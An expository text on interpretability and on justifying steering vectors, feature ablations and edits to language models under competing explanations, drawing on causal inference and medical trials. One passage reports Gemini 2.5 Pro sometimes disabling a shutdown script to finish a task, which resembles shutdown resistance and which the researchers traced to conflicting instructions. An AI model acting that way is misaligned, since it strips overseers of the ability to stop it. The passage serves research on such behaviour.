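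The team can avoid much of this by sampling its test prompts from real use, such as by releasing the edit to 1% of users first. It then doesn't need a theory of which differences matter, because the sample contains them in roughly the right proportions. This works only until use changes, and users who deliberately search for inputs on which the edit fails will change it quickly. The team then needs some understanding of the model even to justify the edit by its results.

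### Three levels of causal claim

Joshi and colleagues use three levels of causal claim, borrowed from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, to explain what different kinds of evidence support. They illustrate the levels with refusal.

At the level of association, a researcher only observes. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, the researcher can conclude that the layer contains information about refusal, but not that it computes refusal, since something in an earlier layer could cause both the activations and the refusal.

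At the level of intervention, the researcher replaces the activation h with a chosen value h̃, written do(h := h̃), lets the rest of the network run, and compares how often the model refuses with and without this replacement. A difference shows that intervening on h changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that the researcher has found the mechanism of refusal or that the effect will hold against new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

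A counterfactual claim is about a single case. For example, after a jailbreak works on a prompt, a researcher might ask what change to the activations would have made the model refuse. The answer holds for that prompt and run. To extend it to other prompts, the researcher needs a structural model, which describes how the relevant variables determine one another.

Evidence from one level does not establish claims at the next. Suppose that ablating a component lowers refusals from 80 prompts in 100 to 50. Perhaps 30 prompts switched from refusal to compliance and the rest stayed the same, or perhaps 50 switched to compliance and 20 switched to refusal. The average is the same in both cases, but an intervention that flips 70 prompts is much harder to rely on than one that flips 30.

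An intervention's effect is easier to measure in a language model than in a patient. A researcher can run the same prompt at temperature 0 with and without the ablation and count the switches, while a doctor cannot give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment. Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable. That seems right for interventions and prompts that nobody has run, but much of the difficulty goes away for a prompt the team can run both ways.

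Joshi and colleagues also surveyed how often interpretability papers use language stronger than their methods support. They took 186 claims from 50 papers and compared the level of each claim's wording with the level of its evidence. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% were worded above their evidence, usually by one level. In a typical case, researchers run a patching experiment, which provides evidence at the level of intervention, and report that they found "the circuit".

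The figure measures how claims are worded, not how often they are wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main classification under human oversight, and seven language models repeated it with only moderate agreement. The scheme also counted hedged claims such as "may encode" as if they were unhedged. When the researchers excused conventional phrases, the share fell to 47%. They explicitly warn against citing the survey as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. For a team choosing an intervention, what the experimenters did is a better guide than the verb in the abstract.

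### How much a team has to identify

Joshi and colleagues propose that different interventions need different amounts of identification. In their scheme, steering may need only blockwise identification, where the evidence fixes the region of activation space that holds a group of related concepts but not the separate directions inside it. Knowledge editing needs elementwise identification, where the evidence fixes each direction except for its scale and order. For example, an editor who wants to change a company's chief executive in a model's answers, but not its headquarters, has to separate the two facts.

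The two SAEs in the previous section agreed on a plane but not on the directions within it, so they identified the block but not its elements. That was enough for removing everything in the plane, but it may not be enough for steering. Adding (1, 0) to the activation (3, 1) gives (4, 1), while adding (0, 1) gives (3, 2), and the later layers may treat these quite differently. Blockwise identification is enough if all the plausible vectors in the block have about the same effect, or if the team chooses among them by testing. Joshi and colleagues list the weakest sufficient identification for steering and editing as an open research question. Their proposal gives some support to treating the hour of steering more leniently than the dose edit, but a steering vector that ran for millions of users would still have the stakes of a large deployment.

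### Judging explanations by their use

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind have moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. They now choose problems for their relevance to safety and measure progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for goals that nobody can yet test directly. They credit the field's practical successes to "highly-incomplete but useful understanding". On this view, an unstable explanation can be worth having if it leads to an intervention that does well on a good proxy task.

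They also recommend trying the simplest methods first. In one of their experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script so that it could finish a set of maths problems, which looked like resistance to shutdown. After reading the model's written reasoning, the team concluded that the model was confused about which of two conflicting instructions took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. Searching for a "shutdown resistance" circuit would have added all the uncertainty of circuit discovery to a problem that a clearer instruction could fix.

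Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, similarly want researchers to judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible outside the field. Their tests include whether an intervention leaves unrelated abilities intact, whether a finding carries over to other seeds, inputs and models, and whether the method beats ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning. They cite a benchmark, AxBench, on which those alternatives often steered models better than interpretability methods did. They also count variation across random seeds against an explanation, because people who have to act on it lose their grounds for trusting it.

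Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task is weak evidence of success on the real goal unless something connects the two. Several internal explanations might account for the proxy success equally well, and some would predict failure elsewhere. In their view, identification requires evidence that rules those out. They point to probes built on SAE features, which fail when the inputs change. They attribute this to training data that never determined which features should carry over.

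They are right that good proxy results don't automatically carry over to new settings. But a team can test the intervention on inputs from the new setting without identifying the model's internal variables. If the intervention passes, the explanations that predicted failure there are wrong about whether it works, which is what the team needs to know. Nanda and colleagues already tell researchers to test on different distributions and to look for ways the proxy could diverge from the goal. They had predicted that SAE probes would generalise better, and learned from work on proxy tasks that the prediction was mostly false.

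Guarantees of identification also depend on assumptions, which may fail in deployment. One method that Joshi and colleagues discuss can provably recover separate concepts, such as sentiment and topic, if the training data contain enough independent variation in them. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the method can't separate them. A team with such data has a specific reason to expect that steering sentiment will also shift the topic, and it can test for that before deployment. The best part of Joshi and colleagues' case is that a team can use the theory to decide where to look for failures it might not have thought to test for, although they acknowledge that they have not yet shown that the theory predicts real failures in advance.

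### Treatments without a mechanism

Medicine has long relied on treatments without knowing how they work. Doctors used aspirin for about a century before anyone identified how it relieves pain, and the mechanism of general anaesthesia is still not well understood. Lithium has stabilised patients' moods for decades without an agreed explanation. In *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, Howick (2011) uses cases including aspirin and anaesthesia to argue that well-controlled comparisons can be enough to establish that a treatment works. Howick is responding to the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson, who hold that a causal claim also needs evidence of a mechanism.

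Waiting for a mechanism can also lead to deaths. The nineteenth-century physician Ignaz Semmelweis had comparative evidence that antiseptic procedures would reduce deaths from childbed fever, but colleagues rejected it, arguably because there was no germ theory to explain it. Russo and Williamson cite the case as evidence that medicine requires mechanisms. Howick replies that mothers and babies died because of that requirement.

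The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows how a plausible mechanism can mislead. Patients who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors widely prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats, reasoning that this would prevent deaths. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covers 1,727 patients whose extra beats had already responded to one of three drugs. The researchers randomly assigned them to continue with a drug or take a placebo. Over about ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%), or roughly one additional death for every 22 people treated.

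Howick takes CAST as a warning against relying on mechanisms. Leefmann contrasts this reading with a fuller history by the philosopher Bennett Holman. On Holman's account, experts disagreed about whether suppressing extra heartbeats would help most patients. Holman says a conference that drug companies helped to organise still chose to base approval on whether a drug suppressed the beats, not on whether patients survived, and marketing then made the hypothesis look more certain than it was. If Holman is right, CAST is weaker evidence against relying on well-established mechanisms than Howick suggests. But it is still a warning for a team with an unstable explanation, because that team's position is much closer to that of the doctors who relied on a contested hypothesis.

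CAST also shows that successful experiments are not enough to justify an intervention if they measure the wrong outcome. Earlier experiments had shown that the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, but the better evidence came from CAST, which measured deaths. A steering vector that reliably lowers a toxicity score could fail in the same way if it makes the model's answers politer but its advice worse.

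Even when a trial measures the right outcome, its results may not hold for patients unlike those it tested. The anti-inflammatory drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65, then killed a significant number of elderly patients in ordinary use. Doctors can also apply negative results too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, objects that doctors extended the CAST findings from heart attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions without direct evidence.

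Knowing the drug's mechanism in the trial patients might not have told the benoxaprofen researchers whether older bodies would handle it differently. Howick and colleagues describe the difficulty, which the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that the mechanism is the same in the elderly, researchers must already know how it works in the elderly, and then they hardly need the original trial. Steel proposes comparing only the stages where the two groups are likely to differ, and often only the late ones, because an early difference matters only if it affects a later stage. Howick and colleagues doubt that doctors usually know enough about the mechanism to choose those stages correctly.

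A team working on a language model can record every activation, run the same prompt with and without the intervention, and try thousands of new inputs in an afternoon. If it suspects the dose edit will behave differently in another language, it can compare the late layers on prompts in both languages and then check the answers. It might still choose the wrong layers, particularly if its explanation changes with the random seed. The choice is safer if the rival explanations agree about what the edit will do in the new language, even if they disagree about how the model stores the dose.

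## When rival explanations predict the same result

A team can justify an intervention without choosing among rival explanations if every explanation that fits the evidence predicts the same outcome. This is the agreement condition. If one of those explanations is correct, the prediction they share is correct too. The team also has to want that outcome, since the explanations could all predict that an edit will turn the output into gibberish.

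Researchers in causal inference, the study of how to learn about causes from data, use much the same idea. *Causal models in string diagrams* (2023) defines a quantity as identifiable from some data if and only if every causal model that would produce those data gives the same value for the quantity. The result of a particular ablation may therefore be identifiable even when the AI model's mechanism is not.

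### Two explanations of one sum

Suppose that two components of a model, X and Y, have had equal values on every input anyone has recorded, and that the output y has always been twice that value. Explanation A is that the model counts X twice and ignores Y, so y = 2X. Explanation B is that it adds the two, so y = X + Y. Each component gets its value from the input separately, and on either explanation the model computes a sum and then outputs it. With X = Y = 3, both explanations give 6, but they don't always agree about what an intervention will do:

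| Intervention | y under A | y under B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| Delete X (set it to 0) | 0 | 3 |
| Delete Y | 6 | 3 |
| Delete both | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract 4 from the sum | 2 | 2 |

A team needs to know which explanation is right if it wants to predict the effect of deleting X, but not if it wants to subtract 4 from the sum or delete both components. It could find out by deleting X once and reading the output. Testing more ordinary inputs would not help, because X and Y are equal on all of them.

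A and B belong to an infinite family of explanations, y = aX + bY with a + b = 2. The records determine a + b, but not a or b separately. Doubling both components gives 12 for every member of the family, since the result depends only on a + b. Deleting X gives 3b, which could be any number. *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy* (Heckman, 2010) calls a similar rule in economics Marschak's Maxim. Jacob Marschak pointed out in 1953 that many policy questions depend only on certain combinations of a model's parameters, which are often much easier to determine than each parameter separately.

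Suppose a third explanation, C, is the same as B except that the sum also feeds a second output, w. Ordinary runs give w = 6 as well, and under A and B that value comes from somewhere else in the model. Subtracting 4 from the sum gives y = 2 under all three explanations, but w stays at 6 under A and B and falls to 2 under C. In a medical assistant, y could be the maximum number of tablets for one drug and w the maximum for another drug that happens to have the same limit. All three explanations predict that the edit will correct the first answer, but only C predicts that it will corrupt the second. In the previous section's terms, C predicts the same efficacy as A and B but lower specificity.

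### Testing until the remaining explanations agree

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turn the agreement condition into a testing procedure. The researcher starts with the set of all candidate models that fit what has been observed. The researcher also decides which interventions are admissible and gives each one a cost, which measures how far it departs from the observed case, and sets a limit R on the cost. The procedure then goes as follows:

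1. Find an admissible intervention, costing at most R, for which at least two remaining candidates predict different outcomes. This is a separating intervention, and by default the procedure picks the cheapest.
2. Run it on the real system.
3. Discard every candidate that predicted the wrong outcome.
4. Repeat until no intervention within the limit separates any two of the remaining candidates.

If the candidates are A and B, deleting X is a separating intervention. If the output is 3, the researcher discards A, and the procedure stops with only B left. If subtracting from the sum is the only admissible intervention, nothing separates A from B, and the procedure stops immediately with both still in the set.

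When the procedure stops, every remaining candidate correctly predicts every admissible intervention within the limit, including untested ones. This holds only if the true model was in the set at the start. The true model never makes a wrong prediction, so the researcher never discards it, and the remaining candidates all agree with it. The researcher does not need to know which candidate is the true model, because the stopping rule only compares predictions. Each round removes at least one candidate, so a set of 64 needs at most 63 interventions and usually far fewer.

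Observation alone cannot give such a guarantee. Suppose two explanations fit all possible observational data but disagree on some share of the admissible interventions. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that any method relying only on observation will have an expected error rate of at least half that share for at least one explanation that fits the data. A and B disagree on two of the four interventions in the table, so the error rate is at least 25% for one of them. An analyst sees the same records whichever explanation is true, so has to give the same predictions, and each disputed prediction can be right under A or B but not both. An analyst who takes one disputed prediction from each explanation still gets one of the four wrong in either case.

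Khanzadeh and colleagues demonstrated the problem with images of three handwritten digits. The first digit determines which of the other two matters: the second if it is below 5, and the third otherwise. The network has to report whether that digit is 5 or more. In the training images, digits of 5 or more were close to red and lower digits close to green, so a network could do the task using either shape or colour. Networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on new images of the same kind. When the researchers recoloured one digit, or swapped it for one on the other side of the threshold, the networks gave the wrong answer, judged by shape, on 26% of the edits. A rule that uses only colour is wrong about as often, so the networks had apparently learned to use colour.

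Adding more images with the same colouring made no difference, but when one training digit in ten had a random colour, the error on edited images fell to about 3% with enough data. The limit on observation therefore applies only to combinations that never appear in the data, for example when Y has always equalled X.

The researchers then ran the procedure on a second group of networks, which processed each digit separately and summarised it in a single number. How much that number depended on shape and how much on colour was an open question. There were infinitely many candidate explanations, so rather than list them, the researchers used an optimisation program to search the whole set for conflicting predictions. They counted two predictions as conflicting if the output probabilities differed by more than 0.05. With a cost limit of 0.5, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions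 per image, out of about 212 admissible ones.

The networks were small enough for the researchers to check the guarantees by running every admissible intervention. The true model was among the candidates for 96% of the images, and for those images every guarantee held, across 1,728 runs. However, each guarantee covers only one image and, at that cost limit, only recolouring, because swapping a digit costs 1, which exceeds the limit. The equivalent for a language model would be a guarantee about one prompt and a limited set of changes to the model's activations.

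### When the true model is missing

Khanzadeh and colleagues also built three networks that none of their candidates described correctly. Each network had a unit that appeared to report the pointer digit, and on ordinary images its value always matched the choice the network made. But the network made the choice through a second pathway and never used the unit. Every candidate predicted that changing the unit would change which digit the network selected, but changing it had no effect.

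The procedure tests an intervention only when the candidate explanations predict different results for it, and they all predicted the same results for interventions on this unit. With a cost limit of 1 and interventions on the unit allowed, 97% of the runs ended with a void guarantee, meaning that some of the predictions it covered were wrong. The procedure gave the researchers no warning of this.

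To catch such failures, the researchers compared the candidates' shared predictions with the real network's behavior on randomly chosen admissible interventions that the procedure had not tried. Twenty of these checks refuted 69% of the void guarantees. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule in the previous section, twenty random checks have about a 95% chance of exposing a guarantee that is wrong on 14% of the interventions it covers. If it is wrong on only 1%, the chance is 18%.

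The procedure still gave correct guarantees for these three networks when the only interventions were image edits. The second pathway responded to the pointer's colour, and some candidates reproduced that behaviour exactly but attributed it to the wrong unit. A team could have relied on those candidates to predict the effect of recolouring the pointer, but not to guide an ablation of the unit.

The procedure would be much harder to use on a language model. In these experiments, each candidate variable corresponded to a single known unit. In a language model, a concept may be spread over many units, so a researcher would first have to learn which activations correspond to which variable, and that step could also depend on the seed or the method. The computation required also grows exponentially in the worst case. For now, the procedure is more useful to most teams as a description of what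 they would have to show than as something they can run.

### Removing a feature and its match

SAEs trained from different seeds learn different features, so a team that removes a feature may wonder whether another seed would have led to the same change in the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, which are vision encoders. They turn an image into vectors and do not produce text, so the numbers may not carry over to language models.

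Li paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in another, choosing the pairs so that their directions matched as closely as possible overall. Li then removed the first feature, recorded the change δ₁ in the encoder's final output, put the feature back, removed its match instead and recorded the change δ₂. The error compares the two changes, summed over a set of 500 images:

ε = Σ‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² / Σ‖δ₁‖²

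An error of 0 means the two removals have exactly the same effect. Li passed a pair if its error was at most 0.25, which means the overall difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change. For example, a match whose removal had the right effect at half the strength would just pass.

The two SAEs from the earlier example, which describe the same plane with different directions, show how a pair can fail. Removing (1, 0) from the activation (3, 1) changes it by (−3, 0), and removing (0.71, 0.71) changes it by (−2, −2). These changes differ by (1, −2), so if the later layers passed them on unaltered, the error would be (1 + 4)/9, or about 0.56.

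Li tested 2,560 matched pairs in each of three settings. The share that passed was 12% in the middle layer of DINOv2, 41% in a late layer of SigLIP, and 70% in a late layer of DINOv2 with a smaller SAE. Li chose the limit of 0.25 and fixed it before the main measurements. A limit of 0.1 would lower the 12% to 7.5% and the 70% to 61%, while a limit of 0.5 would raise them to 16% and 75%. The differences between the settings are therefore much larger than the effect of moving the limit.

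No pair passed when Li replaced the second SAE with one whose directions stayed random throughout training, or when Li shuffled the matches among properly trained features. In a third control, which used SAEs trained on artificial random data, one pair in 5,120 passed. So not just any two features would pass.

The agreement condition compares two explanations' predictions about the same intervention, as in the example with X and Y. Li instead compares two interventions, one from each of two SAEs, and measures whether they have the same effect. If a pair passes, a team can use either SAE for that ablation. If it fails, the team can still remove the first feature and measure what happens, because the effect of removing that exact vector does not depend on what another SAE would have found. But the team should not expect removing the corresponding feature from a new SAE to have the same effect,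 or assume that the feature it removed belongs to the encoder rather than to one training run.

Running the rest of the encoder for every removal is slow, so Li also tried two cheaper ways to predict which pairs would pass. The first rule looks only at directions. It predicts a pass if the cosine similarity is at least 0.96 between the directions the two features add and at least 0.71 between the directions they respond to. It was wrong on 57 to 86 pairs in each setting, or at most 3.4%. The second rule compares what the features actually add to the layer where the removal takes place. It uses the same error as the full test, which at that layer simplifies to

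1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity between the directions that the features add, ρ measures how closely the features match in where they are active and in their relative degree of activity, and r is their relative strength. Two features of equal strength with c = 0.96 and ρ = 0.9 have an error of 0.27 and narrowly fail, although their directions are nearly identical.

The second rule was wrong on only 23 to 34 pairs in each setting. In the middle layer of DINOv2, it added about 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with 1.08 seconds for the full test. Li came up with it after seeing the main results, usually a reason for doubt, but it also beat the first rule on new images and on a new sample of features. It still can't completely replace the full test. Li found one pair that kept passing at the edited layer, with an error of 0.18 on a fresh set of images, but the later layers amplified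 the difference, producing an error of 0.45 at the output.

Wrongly predicting success is worse than wrongly predicting failure, because the team goes ahead with an edit whose effect depends on the seed instead of just discarding a usable match. Li suggests using the quick rule to screen pairs and the full test wherever the final effect matters.

### Who lists the rivals

Suppose the team in the first example deletes X and the output stays at 6. Explanations A and B are then both wrong. One explanation that fits is y = 2 × max(X, Y), where the model doubles whichever component is larger, so Y determines the output when X is missing. (Real models often have backup pathways that compensate in a similar way.) This explanation fits the ordinary records as well as A and B do, but nobody had listed it. The team found its mistake only because A and B predicted different results for deleting X, which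 gave it a reason to run the test.

The physicist Pierre Duhem raised the same problem about experiments meant to decide between two theories. Proving that light is not a stream of particles does not prove that it is a wave, because it could be something no one has thought of yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes a common reply, using the philosopher Philip Kitcher as an example, that the mere possibility of a rival is not a good reason to give up a theory and that a critic has to produce an actual rival. The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford answers that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theories that later replaced their own, even though the evidence they already had also supported those theories.

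Kitcher's reply is less reassuring for a team working on a language model, because rivals are easy to produce. Mahale found thousands of circuits that met the threshold for a single task in GPT-2 small. If a team has only one explanation, it has probably not tried another seed or method. But Stanford's worry is about whether theories are true, and the team only needs to predict what its intervention will do. An explanation nobody has thought of is harmless if it predicts the same outcome for that intervention, as y = 2 × max(X, Y) does for subtracting 4 from the sum.

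Showing that the agreement condition fails is much easier than showing that it holds. *Identifying Causal Effects with the R Package causaleffect* (2018) makes this point about causal effects in general. Proving directly from the definition that an effect is identifiable is often impossible, because it would require comparing every model that fits the data. To prove that it isn't, you only need two models that fit the data but disagree about the effect. A team can therefore start by trying to build one explanation that fits all its evidence and predicts a bad result.

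If the team fails to find one after varying the seed, the prompts and the discovery method, that is some evidence that the condition holds. The evidence is weaker if all the explanations share an assumption, as in Khanzadeh and colleagues' work, where every candidate included the unused unit in the mechanism. The team therefore also needs to check a random sample of the predictions that no explanation contradicts.

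### Which outputs and how much disagreement

Explanation C showed that agreement about one output is little evidence of agreement about others. Khanzadeh and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their guarantee. Two candidates can differ about something inside the system and both remain in the set if the difference never affects the measured output. The team therefore has to choose which outputs to measure before it claims agreement, and include the ones where harm is likely. For the dose edit, these would include the assistant's doses for similar drugs, its answers to the same question in other languages, and its warnings about overdoses.

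*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends designing interventions to tell explanations apart by asking which later quantities should change, which should not, and when. Timing can matter a good deal. Suddenly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song immediately, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Two explanations could make the same predictions for the first hour but different ones for the following month. Similarly, two explanations of a model might predict the same effect from an edit today but differ on whether it will survive further training.

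A claim that rival explanations agree should also state clearly where it applies. *FlyHack* (2026), a study of a network whose wiring follows that of a fly's visual system, found that the measured effects depended on the intervention and that the circuits varied between trained versions of the network. It recommends that a claim about a mechanism specify the model family, the intervention, the way of describing the circuit and the trained network it holds for.

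Explanations rarely predict exactly the same number, so a team has to decide how much disagreement it can accept. That depends on what it would do with each result. If y only has to stay below 4, deleting X is acceptable under both A and B, which predict 0 and 3. But if y is a number of tablets, the difference between 0 and 3 is far too large. A team should set the tolerance before it compares the predictions, or it may be tempted to choose a tolerance that its favourite intervention meets.

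It also matters whether the tolerance applies to each case or to an average. Khanzadeh and colleagues' limit of 0.05 applies to every admissible intervention separately. Li's error is a total over many images, which can hide serious failures. Suppose removing a feature has an effect of the same size on each of 100 images, and removing its match has the same effect on 94 of them and exactly the opposite effect on the other 6. On each of those 6, the difference is twice the original effect, which adds 4 to the total when squared. The error is 24/100, or 0.24, and the pair passes. That may be good enough for the hour of steering in a closed test, but the team with the dose edit needs a limit that applies to each prompt, because six patients in a hundred could otherwise get the wrong dose from an edit that passed.

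## Steering without a unique direction

The usual recipe for a steering vector, the difference of means, often starts from n pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair calls for the wanted behaviour (x⁺) and the other for its opposite (x⁻). With h(x) as the activation at the chosen layer, the vector is the average difference:

v = (1/n) Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

Suppose three pairs of formal and informal prompts give the differences (3, 1, 0), (2, −1, 1) and (1, 0, 2). Their average is v = (2, 0, 1). Three other pairs might give (8, 0, 1), (−4, 3, 1) and (2, −3, 1). These also average to (2, 0, 1), although the second difference points mostly the other way. The average doesn't show how closely the differences agreed, and that agreement affects how reliably steering works.

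### Many vectors with the same output

Suppose the later layers respond only to the first two entries of the activation. Then (2, 0, 1), (2, 0, −5) and (2, 0, 100) all have the same effect, so nobody could tell from the output which one is "the" formality vector.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a general version of this. Let o(h) be the list of scores that the model gives to every possible next token. For small α,

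o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

where the matrix J, called the Jacobian, holds the rate at which each score changes with each entry of the activation. If some vector v₀ has no effect on the scores, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

Steering with v plus any multiple of v₀ therefore gives the same approximate output as steering with v, so infinitely many vectors give that output. In the example, v₀ is (0, 0, 1).

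The proof works only if an ignored direction exists. The number of independent ignored directions is the length of the activation minus the rank of J, and this can be zero because a model has many more tokens than activation entries. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on evidence that the *effective* rank is lower, but this means only that some directions have very little effect rather than none. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so v₀ has to be an ignored direction for all of them. The error in the approximation grows with α², so the result is most reliable for weak steering.

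To estimate how much of the space the later layers ignore, Venkatesh and Kurapath recorded activations on 200 prompts and counted the directions in which the activations varied noticeably. In the middle layers, they found 59 out of 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 127 out of 2,048 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and they treat the rest as ignored. But the later layers might respond strongly to a push along a direction in which activations hardly vary. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't proved that the directions with little variation are the same as the directions the later layers ignore. The sample is also small. If each prompt supplied one activation, the 200 activations could vary in at most 199 directions, so at least 90% of the space would look ignored in any model of this size.

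Where the proof does apply, it is good news for a team that only wants to steer. All the vectors it covers produce the same scores, so they meet the agreement condition and the team can use any of them. What the team can't say is that its vector is the model's own representation of formality. Venkatesh and Kurapath accept this, calling the limitation "representational, not functional", but they also conclude that steering needs more than behavioural testing before anyone can trust it. That doesn't follow from the proof, since two vectors with identical outputs on every prompt are equally safe. (The proof does cover only the next token. The steered activation also feeds the attention heads at later positions, so two vectors could agree on the next word and disagree later in the answer.)

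### Equal effects on a trait

The experiments in the same study are less reassuring. Venkatesh and Kurapath steered both models for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, using 50 pairs of prompts for each vector. Separate classifiers then scored the steered text for the trait. They compared steering with v to steering with v + v⊥, where v⊥ is a random vector perpendicular to v. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two average scores by the spread of the scores, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. Averaged over ten random vectors, d was between 0.06 and 0.19 for every trait in both models.

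These differences could be small because v⊥ is short compared with v, so they don't show that v⊥ has no effect on the later layers. In this test v⊥ has length 1, whatever the length of v. If v has length 20, adding v⊥ turns it by less than 3 degrees, and two nearly identical vectors should have nearly identical effects. A vector perpendicular to v can also affect the later layers. In the example, (0, 1, 0) is perpendicular to (2, 0, 1), but the later layers respond to it fully.

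Some results also exceed the study's own limit. With 50 random directions, d averaged 0.24 to 0.29 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama. In a test across different kinds of prompt, it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute the 0.7 to noisy classifiers, but d is a difference divided by the spread, so noise alone would normally make it smaller.

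They also compared v with the direction along which the activations vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the two had a cosine similarity of −0.54 (an angle of about 123 degrees), yet d was only 0.19. Perhaps the two vectors share a part that affects the model's output and differ mainly in parts that don't. Or perhaps neither changed the sentiment much. Comparing them only with each other can't distinguish these possibilities.

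A more direct test in an appendix gives v⊥ the same length as v and measures changes in the scores for all possible next tokens. For formality in Qwen, steering with v moved the scores 43.73 from their unsteered values, and adding v⊥ moved them another 40.93. Across the five traits, v⊥ moved Qwen's scores 85% to 105% as far as v did, and Llama's 54% to 84% as far. If the later layers ignored v⊥, these figures would be close to zero.

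Venkatesh and Kurapath instead compare the 40.93 with the distance between steering with v and steering with a random vector of the same length, which was 57.78. They take the ratio of 0.71 as a sign that perpendicular vectors disturb the output less than random ones. But in thousands of dimensions, a random vector is itself almost exactly perpendicular to v. The ratio compares steering vectors that are different distances apart, since v and v + v⊥ are one vector-length apart, while v and the random vector are about √2 lengths apart. If the later layers responded equally to every direction, the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. Qwen's ratios run from 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's are lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, which is roughly what the same geometry predicts when v moves the scores further than a random vector does.

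The trait scores and the token scores can both be right. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that v⊥ changes many token scores without pushing them in any consistent direction, so the text stays about as formal as before. The text still changes, though, and the changes could include a number in a medical answer. So if a team finds that two vectors have the same effect on formality, it has evidence only that they match on formality. The team can swap the vectors without further tests if the later layers ignore the difference between them, but equal formality scores don't establish that.

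### How often steering goes the wrong way

A single fixed vector can also have the intended effect on one prompt and the opposite effect on another. Daniel Tan and colleagues reported this in 2024, and Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues looked for the reason in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). They used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each set about one behaviour, such as a model's willingness to accept changes to its goals. For each set, they made a vector from 250 examples at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-chat and tested it on 500 other questions. They measured how much the vector raised the score of the answer that fits the behaviour relative to that of the other answer.

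They tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, and all of them moved the average in the right direction. But 29% to 43% of the questions, depending on the kind of prompt, moved in the wrong direction. For individual behaviours, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. (A move in the wrong direction doesn't always change the answer, because the preferred answer can lose some of its lead and stay ahead.)

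Vectors for the same behaviour from different kinds of prompt worked about equally well, but their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. The vectors differed partly because some prompts included the answer and others stopped just before it, and a model computes different things at those two points. Once there were 200 or more examples, drawing new ones for the same kind of prompt barely changed the vector, with similarities above 0.99. In this case, stability under resampling is a poor guide to whether the intervention works, because a team could collect data until its vector stopped changing and still see a third of its questions move the wrong way.

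### Predicting where steering will work

The agreement between the training pairs is a better guide. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), extends the same work and measures this agreement as the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final vector. In the example at the start of this section, the first three pairs score 0.85 and the other three score 0.31, even though both sets produce the same v. Across the 36 behaviours, higher agreement correlated with larger effects and fewer questions moving the wrong way.

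Braun's other predictor is how well v separates the two groups of training activations. After projecting each activation onto the line through the two group averages, Braun computes

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group. If the means are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If the standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Steering worked better for behaviours with a high d′. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when no single direction approximates the behaviour well.

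A team can compute both measures before steering. The measures predict how well steering a behaviour will work across a whole set of questions, but not which individual questions it will go wrong on. The evidence comes from one 2023 model's answers to multiple-choice questions.

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, makes such predictions with the logit lens, which reads next-token scores from a middle layer. For a concept such as continents, Billa counts how often the lens gives the right answer at each layer. Billa then steers towards one particular answer and records how much its probability rises. Across 24 concepts, the best accuracy at any layer and the largest steering effect had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put the concepts in the same order.)

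Billa argues that a steering vector works to the extent that converting it into token scores favours the target answer. Having the information somewhere in the activations isn't enough, since a trained probe could identify the right answer with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at early layers did nothing. In Gemma-2-2B, Billa steered prompts about London towards Paris. This had no effect at the middle layer, a common default, but at layer 22 the model completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

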